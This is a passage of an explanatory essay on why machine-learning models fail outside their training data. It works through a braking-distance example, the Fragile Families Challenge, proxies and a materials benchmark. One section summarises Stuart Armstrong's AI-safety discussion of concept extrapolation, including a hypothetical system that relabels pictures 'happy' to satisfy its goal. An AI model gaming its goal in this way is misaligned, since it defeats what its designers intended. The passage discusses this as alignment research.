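The biological features helped on every organism, including the yeast, so much of the gain is better learning in general. In the sine experiment, by contrast, both networks fitted the window equally well. Some of the gain is better transfer. On the malaria parasite, the standard transformer scored 0.139 lower than on the yeast, and the version with biological features scored 0.002 lower. On the tuberculosis bacterium, both scored much lower than on the yeast.

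In the last experiment, a network learned to detect tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes. Hospitals stain their samples differently, so the colours vary. The network trained on images from three hospitals and scored 0.998 on new images from them, but only 0.754 on images from another hospital. The researchers then used the physics of dye absorption to estimate how much of each stain every image contained, and redrew all the images with one standard pair of stain colours. The score at the new hospital rose to 0.984. Before the redrawing, 29% of the new hospital's images had average colours inside the region that held 95% of the training images, and afterwards 95% did.

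A cruder method worked just as well. Shifting and scaling each colour channel of each image to the same average and spread, with no model of the stains, gave 0.987. Randomly varying the colours during training gave 0.969. Applying one fixed colour change to every image from every hospital made the result worse, at 0.631. The images needed a step that removed the colour differences between hospitals, and modelling dye absorption accurately was only one way to do this.

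### When the right features are not enough

In the planet experiment, the neural network received the correct logarithms as features and still had an error of 60.9%. In the sine experiment, the same kind of network extrapolated perfectly. The results differ because the sine and cosine of a new x stay inside the training range, while the logarithm of a larger distance does not. The network's tanh units level off outside the training range, so it extrapolates well only when its features stay inside that range. A straight-line fit can extrapolate even when the features leave the range, provided that the target is a linear function of them.

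A straight-line fit can be the wrong choice for the same reason. Aguilar and colleagues tried to predict sin x · cos 2x from the four features sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. The target equals ½(sin 3x − sin x), and no weighted sum of the four features produces sin 3x. The straight-line fit had an error of about 82%, compared with 2.5% for a network, which can multiply features.

A network with the correct features still needs enough data. In one test, a network received the sine and cosine of each of six angles and had to predict the product of the six sines. The test angles were one full turn beyond the training range, so their features looked the same as in training. With 729 training examples the R² was −0.79, worse than guessing the average. It rose to 0.70 with 4,096 examples and 0.99 with 15,625. Scores within the training range were almost identical, so with 729 examples the network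 had failed to learn the product even there, and the shift made little difference.

A learner may also fail to find the right features even when it can represent them. Aguilar and colleagues tested transformers and two other architectures on a task where the correct label depended only on a symbol's place in a repeating cycle. Networks given the exact period had an error of at most 0.2% past the training length. When the networks had to learn the period, their average error past that length ranged from 5.5% to 99.6%, depending on the architecture, the length of the cycle and the number of frequencies. Many of these networks made no errors within the training length.

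Features can also be partly right. In another experiment, the target depended on the sines of two angles, and the network received sines and cosines with slightly wrong frequencies. Always guessing the average would give an error of 0.369.

| Features | Error in the window | Error one turn beyond |
|---|---|---|
| exact frequency | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| frequency 2% too low | 0.006 | 0.052 |
| frequency 10% too low | 0.004 | 0.258 |
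| frequency 25% too high | 0.206 | 0.575 |
| raw angles | 0.012 | 0.554 |

A frequency that is 10% too low still predicts better than both the raw angles and guessing the average. Its error in the window is lower than with the exact frequency, so the training data would not reveal the mistake. But the features fall further behind with distance, by 36° after one full turn and by 180° after five, when every sine has the wrong sign.

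With four angles, correcting only some of the inputs was worse than correcting none. The error beyond the window was 0.353 when the network received raw angles and 0.009 when it received the sine and cosine of all four. When it received the sine and cosine of only one, two or three angles, the error was 0.503, 0.599 and 0.535 respectively. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to the target, which includes the product of all four sines, so a mistake about one angle spoils the contribution of the others. For the planets, a partial correction could help or hurt. Taking the logarithm of only the distance cut the error of the straight-line fit from 63.1% to 14.1%, while taking the logarithm of only the star's mass increased it enormously.

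### Does extrapolation require the exact mechanism?

Rocha and colleagues make the stronger claim that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses for a prediction is *structurally equivalent* to the process that generated the data, meaning that its parts and operations correspond to those of the process for every permitted input. For example, a program that multiplies x by itself is structurally equivalent to squaring, apart from rounding, but a series of straight line segments is not, however closely it fits the training points.

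The condition applies only when the system makes a prediction. Training may use any kind of approximation, and a neural network may help to search for a formula, as long as the system then predicts with the formula itself. The data must also show which of the functions the model can represent is correct. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth curve with fifty teeth exactly, but if the training data cover only three of them, fitting those three does not require it to reproduce the other forty-seven.

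The best evidence for the thesis is that how well a network extrapolates depends on the shape of the target function. A ReLU network can extrapolate |x|, which consists of two straight pieces, with almost no error if the training data include the bend at zero, but the same type of network fails on x². If networks failed from a general lack of data or size, the target's shape should matter less.

A second experiment used the function sin(x² + y²), a pattern of rings around the origin. The training points were between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, and the test points were between 2.2 and 4. A search through possible formulas found the right one. Because the sine repeats, this formula gives 56.3% of the far points a value that already occurs in the training region, and its error on them was about 10⁻¹⁶. A group of six neural networks had an average error of 4.43 on those points, although the function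 stays between −1 and 1. The networks' predictions also differed from one another by much less than they differed from the correct values. Agreement among similar networks is poor evidence for an extrapolation, because they may all be wrong in the same direction.

Including the sine in its list of operations also helped the formula search. When the researchers removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula with a much larger training error. That error was a warning sign, but the difference would be less clear with noisy measurements.

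Rocha and colleagues also explain why a system may extrapolate in one direction but not another. They trained networks to predict 1/r², where r is the distance from a centre. The networks calculated r exactly from the coordinates and learned the mapping from r to 1/r². At unfamiliar angles the error was 0.046, about the same as in training, because r doesn't depend on the angle. At unfamiliar distances it was 4.88, twice that of ordinary networks. In general, a prediction is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to calculate it.

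Small errors can matter more when a system chains many steps. If each step doubles the error it receives and adds 0.0001 of its own, the total after twenty steps may reach about 105. If each step adds the same error but passes on what it receives unchanged, the total is at most 0.002. The argument for exactness is therefore strong only for processes that magnify errors.

Rocha and colleagues say that their thesis is not a theorem. They would count it as refuted if a fitted approximation exactly matched a curved mechanism on test cases chosen to break it. But a model that matches a mechanism exactly on every possible input computes the same function, so if generalising requires an exact match, the thesis is close to true by definition. If "generalises" instead means that the predictions are accurate enough for some purpose, at some distance from the data, approximate models often succeed.

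The braking problem shows how far an approximation can go. A ReLU network that continues the true slope at 20 m/s makes these predictions for a dry road:

| Speed | Straight continuation | True distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m/s | 34.9 m | 35.2 m | 0.8% |
| 25 m/s | 43.7 m | 45.5 m | 4.0% |
| 30 m/s | 58.2 m | 65.5 m | 11.1% |
| 40 m/s | 87.4 m | 116.5 m | 25.0% |

An engineer who can accept an error of 5% could use this model up to 25.8 m/s, even though it represents the mechanism wrongly at every speed in the table. The features with a frequency 2% too low and the colour scaling that contained no model of the stains are also useful approximations. Rocha and colleagues describe a network called GraIL, which predicts missing facts about people or places absent from its training data. They concede that it generalises, although it scores each fact with a fitted function instead of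 applying an exact rule.

The laws in the successful examples are approximations too. The form of Kepler's law above leaves out the planet's mass. For Jupiter, which has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, this puts the period off by about 0.05%. Rocha and colleagues could reply that they require equivalence only to the mechanism "as the problem presents it". But then someone has to decide which details the problem leaves out, which means judging how much error is acceptable.

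### Predictions from weaker assumptions

An engineer may know something about the braking law without knowing its form. The assumptions in the table are cumulative, and the last column gives what the two dry measurements imply at each step.

| Assumption about the dry road | Distance at 40 m/s |
|---|---|
| none | anything |
| a faster car never stops sooner | at least 29.1 m |
| each extra m/s also adds at least as much distance as the last | at least 72.8 m |
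| the law is also a power law | 116.5 m |

The straight line that failed as a prediction is a correct lower limit here. An upper limit also requires an assumption about how quickly the curve can steepen. Suppose that the slope at a speed of 20 m/s is known from many measurements, and that the slope rises by no more than 0.2 for each extra metre per second. The distance at 40 m/s must then be between 87.4 and 127.4 m. The assumption is correct because the true rate, 0.146, is below the assumed maximum.

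A suitable assumption about noise can justify predictions outside the range of the recorded inputs. Aguilar and colleagues mention engression, a method by Shen and Meinshausen. It assumes that the output only rises or only falls as the input increases, and that noise affects the input before the input determines the output. The braking example would fit the noise assumption if the speedometer were inaccurate and the braking distance depended on the true speed. Some cars recorded at 20 m/s would really be travelling at 22 m/s, so their stops would give information about speeds beyond the recorded range.

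The learner can use data from inside the window to work out how far these stops reach. Suppose that at a recorded speed of 15 m/s, one stop in twenty is longer than the typical stop at 17 m/s. If the speedometer errs in the same way at every speed, then one stop in twenty at a recorded 20 m/s is longer than 35.2 m, the typical distance for 22 m/s. The learner doesn't have to choose between a power law and an exponential. But the method reaches only about as far beyond the window as the speedometer's errors do, and gives wrong answers if the variation comes from the measurement of distance instead. Going further requires an assumption about the shape of the curve, as in Šola and colleagues' work on drug combinations.

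How much an engineer has to assume depends on the question. Assuming that stopping distance grows at least as fast as before is enough to rule out stopping within 60 m from 40 m/s. Neither that assumption nor the limit on how quickly the curve steepens settles whether 100 m would be enough. The power law does, because it gives a stopping distance of 116.5 m.

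## When the features cannot determine the answer

The third claim about the braking model was that it would give the right distance for a car with worn tyres, although nobody had recorded the tread. Suppose the record now contains thousands of wet stops at 20 m/s, so neither the speed nor the combination is new. The claim can still fail, because cars with worn tyres and cars with good ones can both be recorded as "wet, 20 m/s".

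### Two cases with the same features

Write φ for the feature map, so that φ(a) is the list of features for case a. A *feature collision* is a pair of cases, a and b, with identical features and different correct answers. A model's prediction is some function f of the features, so

if φ(a) = φ(b), then f(φ(a)) = f(φ(b)).

The two predictions are the same but the correct answers differ, so at least one prediction is wrong, regardless of the model's size or how much data it has.

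*Feature sufficiency* in its strict form means that the features fix the target, so there are no collisions. A weaker form is enough for predicting probabilities. The words "fair coin" don't fix the next toss, but they fix its chance of heads at one half wherever someone tosses the coin. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) writes this condition as

Pᵉ(Y | Z = z) = Pᵉ′(Y | Z = z)

for every two environments e and e′, where Z is the set of factors that matter for the target Y.

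A similar condition applies to systems that learn by acting. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Irpan and Song's "principle of unchanged optimality", which holds that a test of generalisation should supply enough information for a single policy, or rule for choosing actions, to be optimal in every environment. If a driving system receives only the speed and the surface, no single moment to brake is best for both good and worn tyres. A single policy could be optimal for both if the system could briefly test the brakes first, because the car's response would depend on the grip.

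Whether the features are sufficient also depends on what the system must predict. On a wet road at 20 m/s, a car with good tyres stops in 51.0 m. With worn tyres and a friction coefficient of 0.25, it stops in 400/(2 × 0.25 × 9.81) = 81.5 m. Speed and surface therefore can't determine whether the car stops within 60 m, but they do determine that it stops within 90 m, since it does so with either kind of tyre.

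### The ceiling on accuracy

Collisions limit how well any model can score. When several cases share the features x, a classifier does best by giving the most common answer among them. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed

Σₓ P(x) · max_y P(y | x),

the share of cases in which the most common answer for their features is correct. If 10% of the cars have worn tyres, a model that answers "yes" to "does it stop within 60 m?" is right 90% of the time, and no model with the same features can do better.

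For a numerical target, let m(x) be the average target among cases with features x. The average squared error of any prediction rule f splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²].

The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average cancel out. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) call the first part irreducible error and the second learning error. A better model or more training cases can reduce only the learning error. Irreducible error is fixed for a given target and set of features, but recording another feature can reduce it.

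### Two fleets of cars

In a fleet where 10% of the cars have worn tyres, the prediction with the lowest squared error for a wet road at 20 m/s is

0.9 × 51.0 + 0.1 × 81.5 = 54.0 m.

Predicting 54.0 m gives the smallest average squared error of any single prediction, even though no car in the fleet stops in that distance. In a second fleet, where half the cars have worn tyres, the best prediction is 66.3 m. The table gives root-mean-square errors.

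| Share of worn tyres | Best prediction | Error of the best prediction | Error when predicting 54.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.0 m | 9.2 m | 9.2 m |
| 50% | 66.3 m | 15.3 m | 19.6 m |

More data from the first fleet would estimate its average more precisely, but that average would still be 54.0 m. For the features x and tyre condition u, the distances in a fleet follow

P_fleet(Y | x) = Σᵤ P_fleet(u | x) · P(Y | x, u).

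The physics, P(Y | x, u), is the same for both fleets. Only the share of worn tyres differs, and the share in the second fleet can't be worked out from the first fleet's data. A model with no learning error in the first fleet has a learning error of 12.2 m in the second, on top of the irreducible error.

The comparison makes sense only because both fleets include wet stops at 20 m/s. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that outside the training support there is no unique old relation to compare with the new one.

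An engineer can still measure the tread, so that cars with good and worn tyres no longer share the same features. Someone who knows the stopping distance for each kind of tyre and the share of worn tyres in the second fleet can calculate that fleet's average, 66.3 m, without new braking tests. If the aim is to leave enough room, 81.5 m is safe for every car in either fleet, although it is a poor estimate of the average.

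### Five causes of the same mistake

A wrong distance for a car with worn tyres can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the information | The record has no entry for tread | Measure the tread |
| The encoding discarded it | The record turns millimetres of tread into "legal" or "illegal" | Go back to the original measurement |
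| A proxy no longer tracks it | Mileage stood in for tread, but the new fleet changes its tyres early | Check the link, or measure the tread |
| The model cannot use it | The model can only add the effects of speed and tread | Use another class of models |
| The target has no settled meaning | An electric car slows as soon as the driver lifts off the accelerator, so braking could start there or at the brake pedal | Decide what the target should mean |

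Recording a feature helps only if the feature varies in the training data. *Parameter-Efficient Conditioning for Material Generalization in Graph-Based Simulators* (2025) describes a neural network trained to simulate collapsing piles of grains, all with an internal friction angle of 30°. Adding the angle as an input would not have helped the network simulate grains with other angles, which move quite differently.

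Encoding can discard measured information. Tyres with 2 mm and 8 mm of tread are both legal in many countries, so a feature that records only whether a tyre is legal gives them the same value. A network can also lose information in its own feature map. Tread depth has little effect on braking on a dry road, so keeping it barely improves the predictions of a network trained only on dry stops. If an engineer then retrains only the network's last layer on wet roads, that layer's inputs may no longer contain the tread depth.

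A model can fail because its model class is wrong, even when no two cases with the same features have different answers. On a wet road, worn tyres add 7.6 m to the braking distance at 10 m/s and 30.6 m at 20 m/s. The best additive rule misses each of the four distances by 5.7 m, while a multiplicative rule fits them all using the same features. One model's failure therefore doesn't show that the features lacked the information.

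### What surveys missed about children's lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well detailed records predict people's lives. It used data from a long-running study of children born around 2000 in large American cities. Hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes, including each child's average school grade at age 15 on a scale from 1 to 4. They had 12,942 features, collected between birth and age nine, and could train on 2,121 children with known grades.

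The best algorithm predicted grades for held-out families with an R² of 0.19, so its squared error was only 19% lower than if it had always guessed the training average. The held-out families came from the same study as the training families, so a shift between populations can't explain the low score.

To find out what the algorithms had missed, Lundberg and colleagues carried out 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They chose families outside the training set and deliberately included many whose grades were far from the best algorithm's predictions. The main interviewer in each case knew neither the real grade nor the predicted one. Three of the cases, with the researchers' pseudonyms, are:

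| Child | Predicted grade | Reported grade | What the features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He moved his online schooling to the basement, where he played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour and several relatives helped to raise her |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She had severe conflicts with her mother |

The surveys stopped at age nine, so they could not have recorded Charles's move to the basement years later. His grades recovered when his mother found out. The death of another child's father, also after the last survey, had a longer effect. The survey could in principle have asked about Lola's support network, however.

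Hennessey's case involves a coarse encoding. When asked at nine how close she felt to her mother, she chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. The algorithm could not distinguish her from children with much milder problems who gave the same answer.

These interviews are good evidence that important information was missing, but they can't show how much of the error came from its absence. The researchers chose many of the families because the predictions for them had failed, and the families already knew how the children's lives had turned out. The interviews also didn't reveal a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

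Researchers also cannot measure the irreducible error directly from the data. It is the spread of grades among children with identical answers, and probably no two children in the study gave identical answers, since even if every feature were a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2^12,942 possible sets. The score of 0.19 shows that the features allow at least that much accuracy, but a better learner might have predicted the grades more accurately from the same features.

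Lundberg and colleagues explain why more data may not make the predictions accurate. Data on more children would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. More features would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because the model would have more to estimate. Even after an expert had cut the list to 1,000 features, a linear model with pairwise interactions would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from 2,121 children. They expect low accuracy to be common for such predictions, with possible exceptions where the time span is very short or an earlier value of the outcome predicts the later one well.

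### Proxies for what nobody recorded

Mileage can serve as a *proxy* for tread, but only while the two stay correlated. Suppose half the cars in a fleet have worn tyres, and 90% of the cars with worn tyres are recorded as high mileage and 90% of those with good tyres as low mileage. On a wet road at 20 m/s, the best predictions of braking distance are 78.5 m for high mileage and 54.0 m for low. Using mileage cuts the root-mean-square error from 15.3 m to 9.2 m.

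In a fleet that replaces the tyres on its high-mileage cars, the mileage entry might match tyre wear in only 10% of cars. Half of the tyres would still be worn, but the error would rise to 26.1 m, much worse than if the system ignored mileage. Using mileage reduces the error only when the entry matches in more than 70% of cars. A proxy can therefore weaken considerably before it does harm, and whether to use it depends on how much its link to the missing feature is likely to change.

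Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a condition under which a learner can anticipate such a change from training. A feature's *variation* is the largest difference between its distributions in any two environments for cases with the same label. They call a problem learnable if there is a function s such that every feature informative enough in training has a variation of at most s(v) across all environments, where v is its variation in training. The function must satisfy s(0) = 0 and approach 0 as v does, so a feature that hardly varies in training can't vary much elsewhere.

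Their example of an unlearnable problem resembles the red circles and blue squares. In training, zeros always have a red background and ones always have a blue one, but elsewhere the colours are reversed. The variation of colour is zero in training but as large as possible overall, so no function s meets the condition. Every picture shows the shape of the digit, so the features are sufficient, but nothing in the training data indicates that colour is only a proxy. If mileage had matched tread in 90% of cars in one training fleet and 60% in another, the difference would have indicated that mileage was only a proxy for tread.

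An unrecorded factor can reverse an apparent effect. If cars with worn tyres travel at 17 m/s on a wet road and cars with good tyres travel at 20 m/s, the faster cars stop in about 8 m less. A model given only the speed would predict that braking distance falls as speed rises. This is Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses the trend found within each one.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) produced the paradox in simulated data where the average of a hidden factor differed between environments. The target rose with the recorded feature inside each environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. Several methods designed to generalise to new environments made the same mistake, including one that evens out a model's error across the training environments.

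Adding summary statistics of the recorded feature for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, restored the right direction. In the braking example, a fleet's average speed would similarly hint at how many of its tyres are worn. Adding a proxy for the hidden factor improved the predictions further, and a model that received the hidden factor itself did best.

Reddy and colleagues use this mechanism to explain a result by Nastl and Hardt on 16 real tabular datasets. On both familiar and shifted data, models that used every available feature did better than models restricted to likely causes of the target. The extra features may have stood in for missing causes. If so, their relationship to those causes must have held well enough in these datasets, but it may not hold in others.

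According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), changes in the relation between features and target are widespread in tables about people, because these tables often leave out relevant variables. Shifts in the inputs are the main problem for images, where people in different places will usually agree on a label such as "dog".

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) studies the problem using 7,650 pairs of training and test locations from three American census datasets on income, moving house and public health insurance. Its method turns each table row into text for a language model to encode, and can add information about the location to make up for missing variables.

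Some information helps a model only in the settings it was trained on. Reddy and colleagues give the example of predicting which households receive food stamps, where eligibility rules differ between American states. Recording the state's name would distinguish households from different training states but give the model no information about the rules in a new one. Recording the state's income limit could also help in a new state, if the limit varied in training and the model learned how it affects eligibility.

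### When another dataset has the missing feature

Sometimes the missing feature is available, but only in a dataset that lacks the target. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2024) studies *out-of-variable generalisation*, which is prediction when no single training dataset contains all the variables of the new setting. It can be necessary even if the underlying distribution never changes.

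In one example, a medical laboratory records lifestyle X₁, a blood test X₂ and a disease Y. A second laboratory records the same blood test and genetic data X₃, but not the disease, and wants to predict the disease from these two features. If the three causes of the disease are independent, the blood test and lifestyle provide no information about a patient's genes.

The two laboratories share one constraint. For any blood-test result, the first laboratory's predictions averaged over lifestyles must equal the second's averaged over genes. Guo and colleagues prove that this constraint does not determine the second laboratory's rule, since rules arbitrarily far from the correct one also satisfy it.

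The braking example shows why. Suppose a test track records braking distances but not tread, and a garage records the tread of the same fleet but not distances. On a wet road at 20 m/s, the average distance is 54.0 m, and 10% of the tyres are worn. If good tyres stop the car in g metres and worn tyres in w metres, then 0.9g + 0.1w = 54.0. The true values, g = 51.0 and w = 81.5, satisfy this equation, but so do g = 50.0 and w = 90.3, or g = w = 54.0.

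The spread of the individual distances contains more information. Nine cars in ten stop 3.1 m before the average and the tenth stops 27.5 m after it. Guo and colleagues use the average cube of these residuals. If ∂ is the slope of the target with respect to X₃, and ε is normally distributed noise, the residual is approximately ∂ · (X₃ − μ₃) + ε, where μ₃ is the mean of X₃. Cubing it and taking the average gives

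E[residual³] = ∂³ · E[(X₃ − μ₃)³].

The other terms vanish because X₃ − μ₃ and ε are independent and have mean zero, and because ε is symmetric. The squared residuals would be less useful, since they also include the noise variance and don't show the slope's sign.

For the cars, the average cube is about 2,059. A feature that equals 1 for a tenth of the cars and 0 for the rest has an average cubed deviation of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072. Dividing 2,059 by 0.072 gives about 28,600, whose cube root is 30.6 m. This is the extra distance for worn tyres, although nobody measured tread and distance on the same car. Since the overall average is 54.0 m, the average is 51.0 m for good tyres and 81.5 m for worn ones. If we then learn that half of the tyres in the second fleet are worn, we can calculate that fleet's average as 66.3 m.

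The method depends on the strong assumptions that tread is independent of the recorded causes, that its distribution is known, that its effect is approximately linear, and that no other unrecorded cause has a lopsided distribution. If one car in twenty had faulty brakes, the estimated effect of worn tyres would include part of the effect of the brakes. The method would fail on data from a fleet with 50% worn tyres, because the residuals would be symmetrical and both average cubes would be zero.

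Guo and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 10,000 training cases and lopsided inputs. The table gives the average squared error over five random functions of each type.

| Method | Separate effects | With interactions | With squared terms too |
|---|---|---|---|
| training on complete data | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| cubed residuals | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| setting X₁ to its average | 0.45 | 0.48 | 1.50 |
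| using only the shared feature | 0.52 | 0.80 | 1.75 |

For the first two types, the method did nearly as well as training on complete data. Squared terms break its assumption about the slope, but it still did better than the two simple alternatives. These averages are rough because the results varied a lot between functions. In another test, a model trained on about 100 complete cases did as well as the method did with 100,000 cases that lacked X₃. Collecting a hundred complete records is probably the better choice when possible. Guo and colleagues say they are far from having a robust method for practical problems.

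Other assumptions allow simpler solutions. Suppose laboratory tests measure how tread and surface determine friction, and track tests measure how friction and speed determine distance. If tread affects distance only through friction, chaining the two results predicts distance from tread. More generally, if the causal structure is known and each variable appears in some dataset together with all its direct causes, the datasets determine the joint distribution of all the variables. A known link between features can also be enough. If a reliable formula converts tread to mileage, a model that predicts distance from mileage also works for a car when only its tread is recorded.

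### When the concept has no settled meaning

More measurement can't supply the correct answer if nobody has decided what counts as correct. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, discusses this problem for goals in AI systems. Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls it *model splintering* when the concepts behind a goal break down as the model of the world changes. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the old concept to the new model.

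Temperature is one of his examples. People once judged it by how hot or cold something felt. Physicists now define it by how energy changes with entropy, and neuroscientists study the feeling of heat. In winter, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same physical temperature. Whether the metal is "colder" depends on which modern concept replaces the old one, and knowing the position of every atom in both railings wouldn't settle that choice.

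Armstrong's simplest AI example uses pictures of people, with the word "happy" on every picture of a smiling person and "sad" on all the others. A system learns to seek "happy" pictures and later gains the ability to change the text, so it can put "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. The training labels don't show whether the goal was about faces or words, so Armstrong wants the system to notice that the two no longer have to match and generate several candidate goals.

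Unlabelled data can help find the candidates. In another example, each training picture has either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but hundreds of small curves and lines would also separate the two classes. The useful candidates are the upper and lower digits if new, unlabelled pictures pair a zero with a one, or the left and right halves if they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another. These pictures show which features can vary independently, but not which one the label refers to.

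Armstrong places all such cases on a continuum, from recognising a repainted car to a change in basic physics. This continuum includes two different problems. The designer of the "happy" pictures probably knows that faces matter, and could teach the system this with one labelled picture of a sad face with the word "happy". With temperature, there was no label to discover, because people before modern physics hadn't chosen between the two meanings.

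Armstrong has also proposed a formal account in which a world model consists of features and probabilities that relate them. Moving to a new model requires translating between the two sets of features. For example, the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature, and a model of moving atoms can reproduce it statistically in simple cases. With several kinds of atom, the law may hold only approximately. He says the formalism is general enough to include both successful and failed extrapolations, but he is unsure whether it is useful beyond helping people think.

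Filan objects that any new feature creates new ways to extend a concept. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, grows longer almost every day. A wish for a high bank balance could mean wanting it high always, or wanting it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Both readings fit all past behaviour. Armstrong accepts that this happens constantly but replies that few of the possible extensions are acceptable. He would ignore such a sudden reversal unless something in the person's behaviour or preferences hinted at it.

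Armstrong also suggests combining the candidate goals cautiously. For the "happy" pictures, a system could produce smiling people with the word "happy", which satisfies both readings. Filan points out that this fails for the bank balance, because once the blockchain reaches the critical length, the goal is a high balance under one reading and a low balance under the other. Armstrong agrees that directly opposed goals are hard to combine and calls the cautious combination a placeholder for a fuller method.

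Armstrong's reply to the blockchain example is reasonable as a default, and people make the same assumption whenever they expect a familiar rule to hold tomorrow. But it requires judging which changes are relevant, and Armstrong says the clear judgements in Filan's examples are human ones. A system would have to learn these judgements from examples too, and extend them to new situations. Armstrong thinks how well this can work is mostly an experimental question.

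## Tests that tell the three cases apart

If the braking model fails on a wet road at 20 m/s, an engineer can add stops that combine the two values. If it fails at 40 m/s, the engineer can look for a better reason to prefer one curve to another. If it fails on worn tyres, somebody has to measure the tread. The size of the error doesn't show which remedy will work, but five steps can narrow down the cause:

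1. Name the factors that the target depends on.
2. Tabulate which values and combinations of these factors occur in training.
3. Search for feature collisions.
4. Hold out combinations, ranges and whole groups, one kind at a time.
5. Train a comparison model on labelled data from the new setting.

### What to check before training

The list of factors has to come from knowledge of the subject, because the dataset's columns omit whatever nobody recorded. For braking, an engineer might write:

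| Factor | Recorded | Values in training | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed | yes | 10 and 20 m/s | 40 m/s is an extrapolation |
| surface | yes | dry and wet | wet at 20 m/s is a recombination |
| slope | no | level roads only | a hill is out of range, and the model has no feature for it |
| tread | no | unknown | the features may not fix the distance |

A full table of combinations soon becomes too large. Five factors with ten values each have 100,000 combinations, but separate tables for the ten pairs of factors have only 1,000 cells in total. These tables show every missing pair of values, but they don't reveal a missing combination of three values if every pair within it occurs.

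The engineer searches for collisions by grouping cases with identical features and comparing their answers. Suppose two cars, both recorded as "wet, 20 m/s", stop in 51.0 m and 81.5 m. Repeating both stops helps separate noise from a missing feature. If each car stops in about the same distance as before, the record lacks something that differs between the cars. If each car's distances vary by 30 m, the cause is noise or something that changes from one stop to the next.

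Finding no collision is weak evidence when there are few cases. If 10% of cars have worn tyres, the chance that a group of n cars includes at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten cars and 96% for thirty. If only 1% have worn tyres, it takes 299 cars to reach 95%. If the old fleet had no worn tyres, its data contain no such collision, so the search should include any labelled cases from the new setting.

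Exact matches are rare when there are many features, so the engineer can instead compare close neighbours and see how much their answers differ as the distance between them shrinks. If the difference levels off well above the spread of repeated measurements, a feature is probably missing. This doesn't work for data like the Fragile Families survey, where even the closest neighbours may be far apart.

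### Three kinds of held-out data

A random split tests only familiar kinds of cases, so it is the baseline. Suppose a larger braking record covers several fleets, both surfaces, and speeds from 5 to 30 m/s.

| Held-out cases | Likely cause if the model fails only here |
|---|---|
| all wet stops above 15 m/s, with dry stops at those speeds kept | it combines speed and surface wrongly |
| all stops above 25 m/s | its rule continues wrongly at higher speeds |
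| one whole fleet | an unrecorded factor differs between fleets |

The first test withholds a large block of combinations because a network can fill in a single missing one by blending its neighbours. The second test shows only whether the rule holds for another 5 m/s, so passing it is limited evidence that the rule holds at 40 m/s.

Each test is informative only if it changes one thing. A held-out fleet may also drive faster than the others, or more often in the rain, so the engineer can limit scoring to stops whose combination of speed and surface occurs in training. Any extra error on those stops can't come from a new speed or a new combination of speed and surface.

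### A comparison model from the new setting

The engineer trains a comparison model on labelled cases from the new setting, using the same features and model class as the original, then tests it on other cases from that setting.

In the earlier example of two fleets, a model trained on the fleet with 10% worn tyres had a root-mean-square error of 19.6 m on the fleet with 50% worn tyres. A comparison model trained on the second fleet would have an error of 15.3 m. The squared errors are 383 and 234, so about 39% of the original squared error came from training on the wrong fleet. The other 61% remains for any model that receives only speed and surface.

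A further check can usually separate the possible causes.

| Comparison model | Result of a further check | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| fails | repeated measurements of one case vary as much as the errors | noise |
| fails | a more flexible model succeeds with the same features | the model class |
| fails | adding a feature removes the error | a missing feature |
| fails | the error keeps falling with more labels | too few labels |
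| succeeds | another learner succeeds with the old data | the first learner's assumptions |
| succeeds | the old data contain no similar cases | a gap in the old data |
| succeeds | old and new cases with the same features have different answers | a changed relation |

The last row matters because a comparison model can succeed even if the same features go with different targets in the two settings. After resurfacing, the wet stopping distance from 10 m/s fell from 12.7 m to 10.2 m. Separate models can learn the two distances, but a single model trained equally on both would predict about 11.5 m and miss each by about 1.3 m. The engineer should also train one model on the pooled data. If it fails where the two separate models succeed, and a more flexible pooled model fails too, the record needs a feature that distinguishes the surfaces.

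### More than 700 tests on materials

The materials study by Li and colleagues, whose main results appeared at the start, shows how much a group label can hide. Li and colleagues published it in *Communications Materials* in 2025, but the figures here are from the 2024 preprint.

The study used three databases of calculated material properties, with about 76,000, 146,000 and one million entries. For each task, the test materials were those that contained a certain element, contained any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or had a certain type of crystal symmetry. The study kept only tasks with at least 200 test materials.

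Five kinds of model predicted the formation energy. Random forests and boosted trees used 273 hand-designed descriptors of composition and structure. A neural network used the electron density, a graph network used the arrangement of atoms, and a language model used a text description of the crystal. Li and colleagues tuned each model once on familiar materials and kept those settings for every task, so different settings might have improved some of the poor scores.

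On the database with 146,000 entries, the graph network reached an R² of 0.996 on a random split, and the boosted trees reached 0.979. When one element was left out of training, the graph network scored above 0.95 on 85% of tasks and the boosted trees on 68%. New crystal symmetries were even easier. The graph network scored above 0.95 on every space group, the finest of the three symmetry classes, and above 0.98 on 88% of them.

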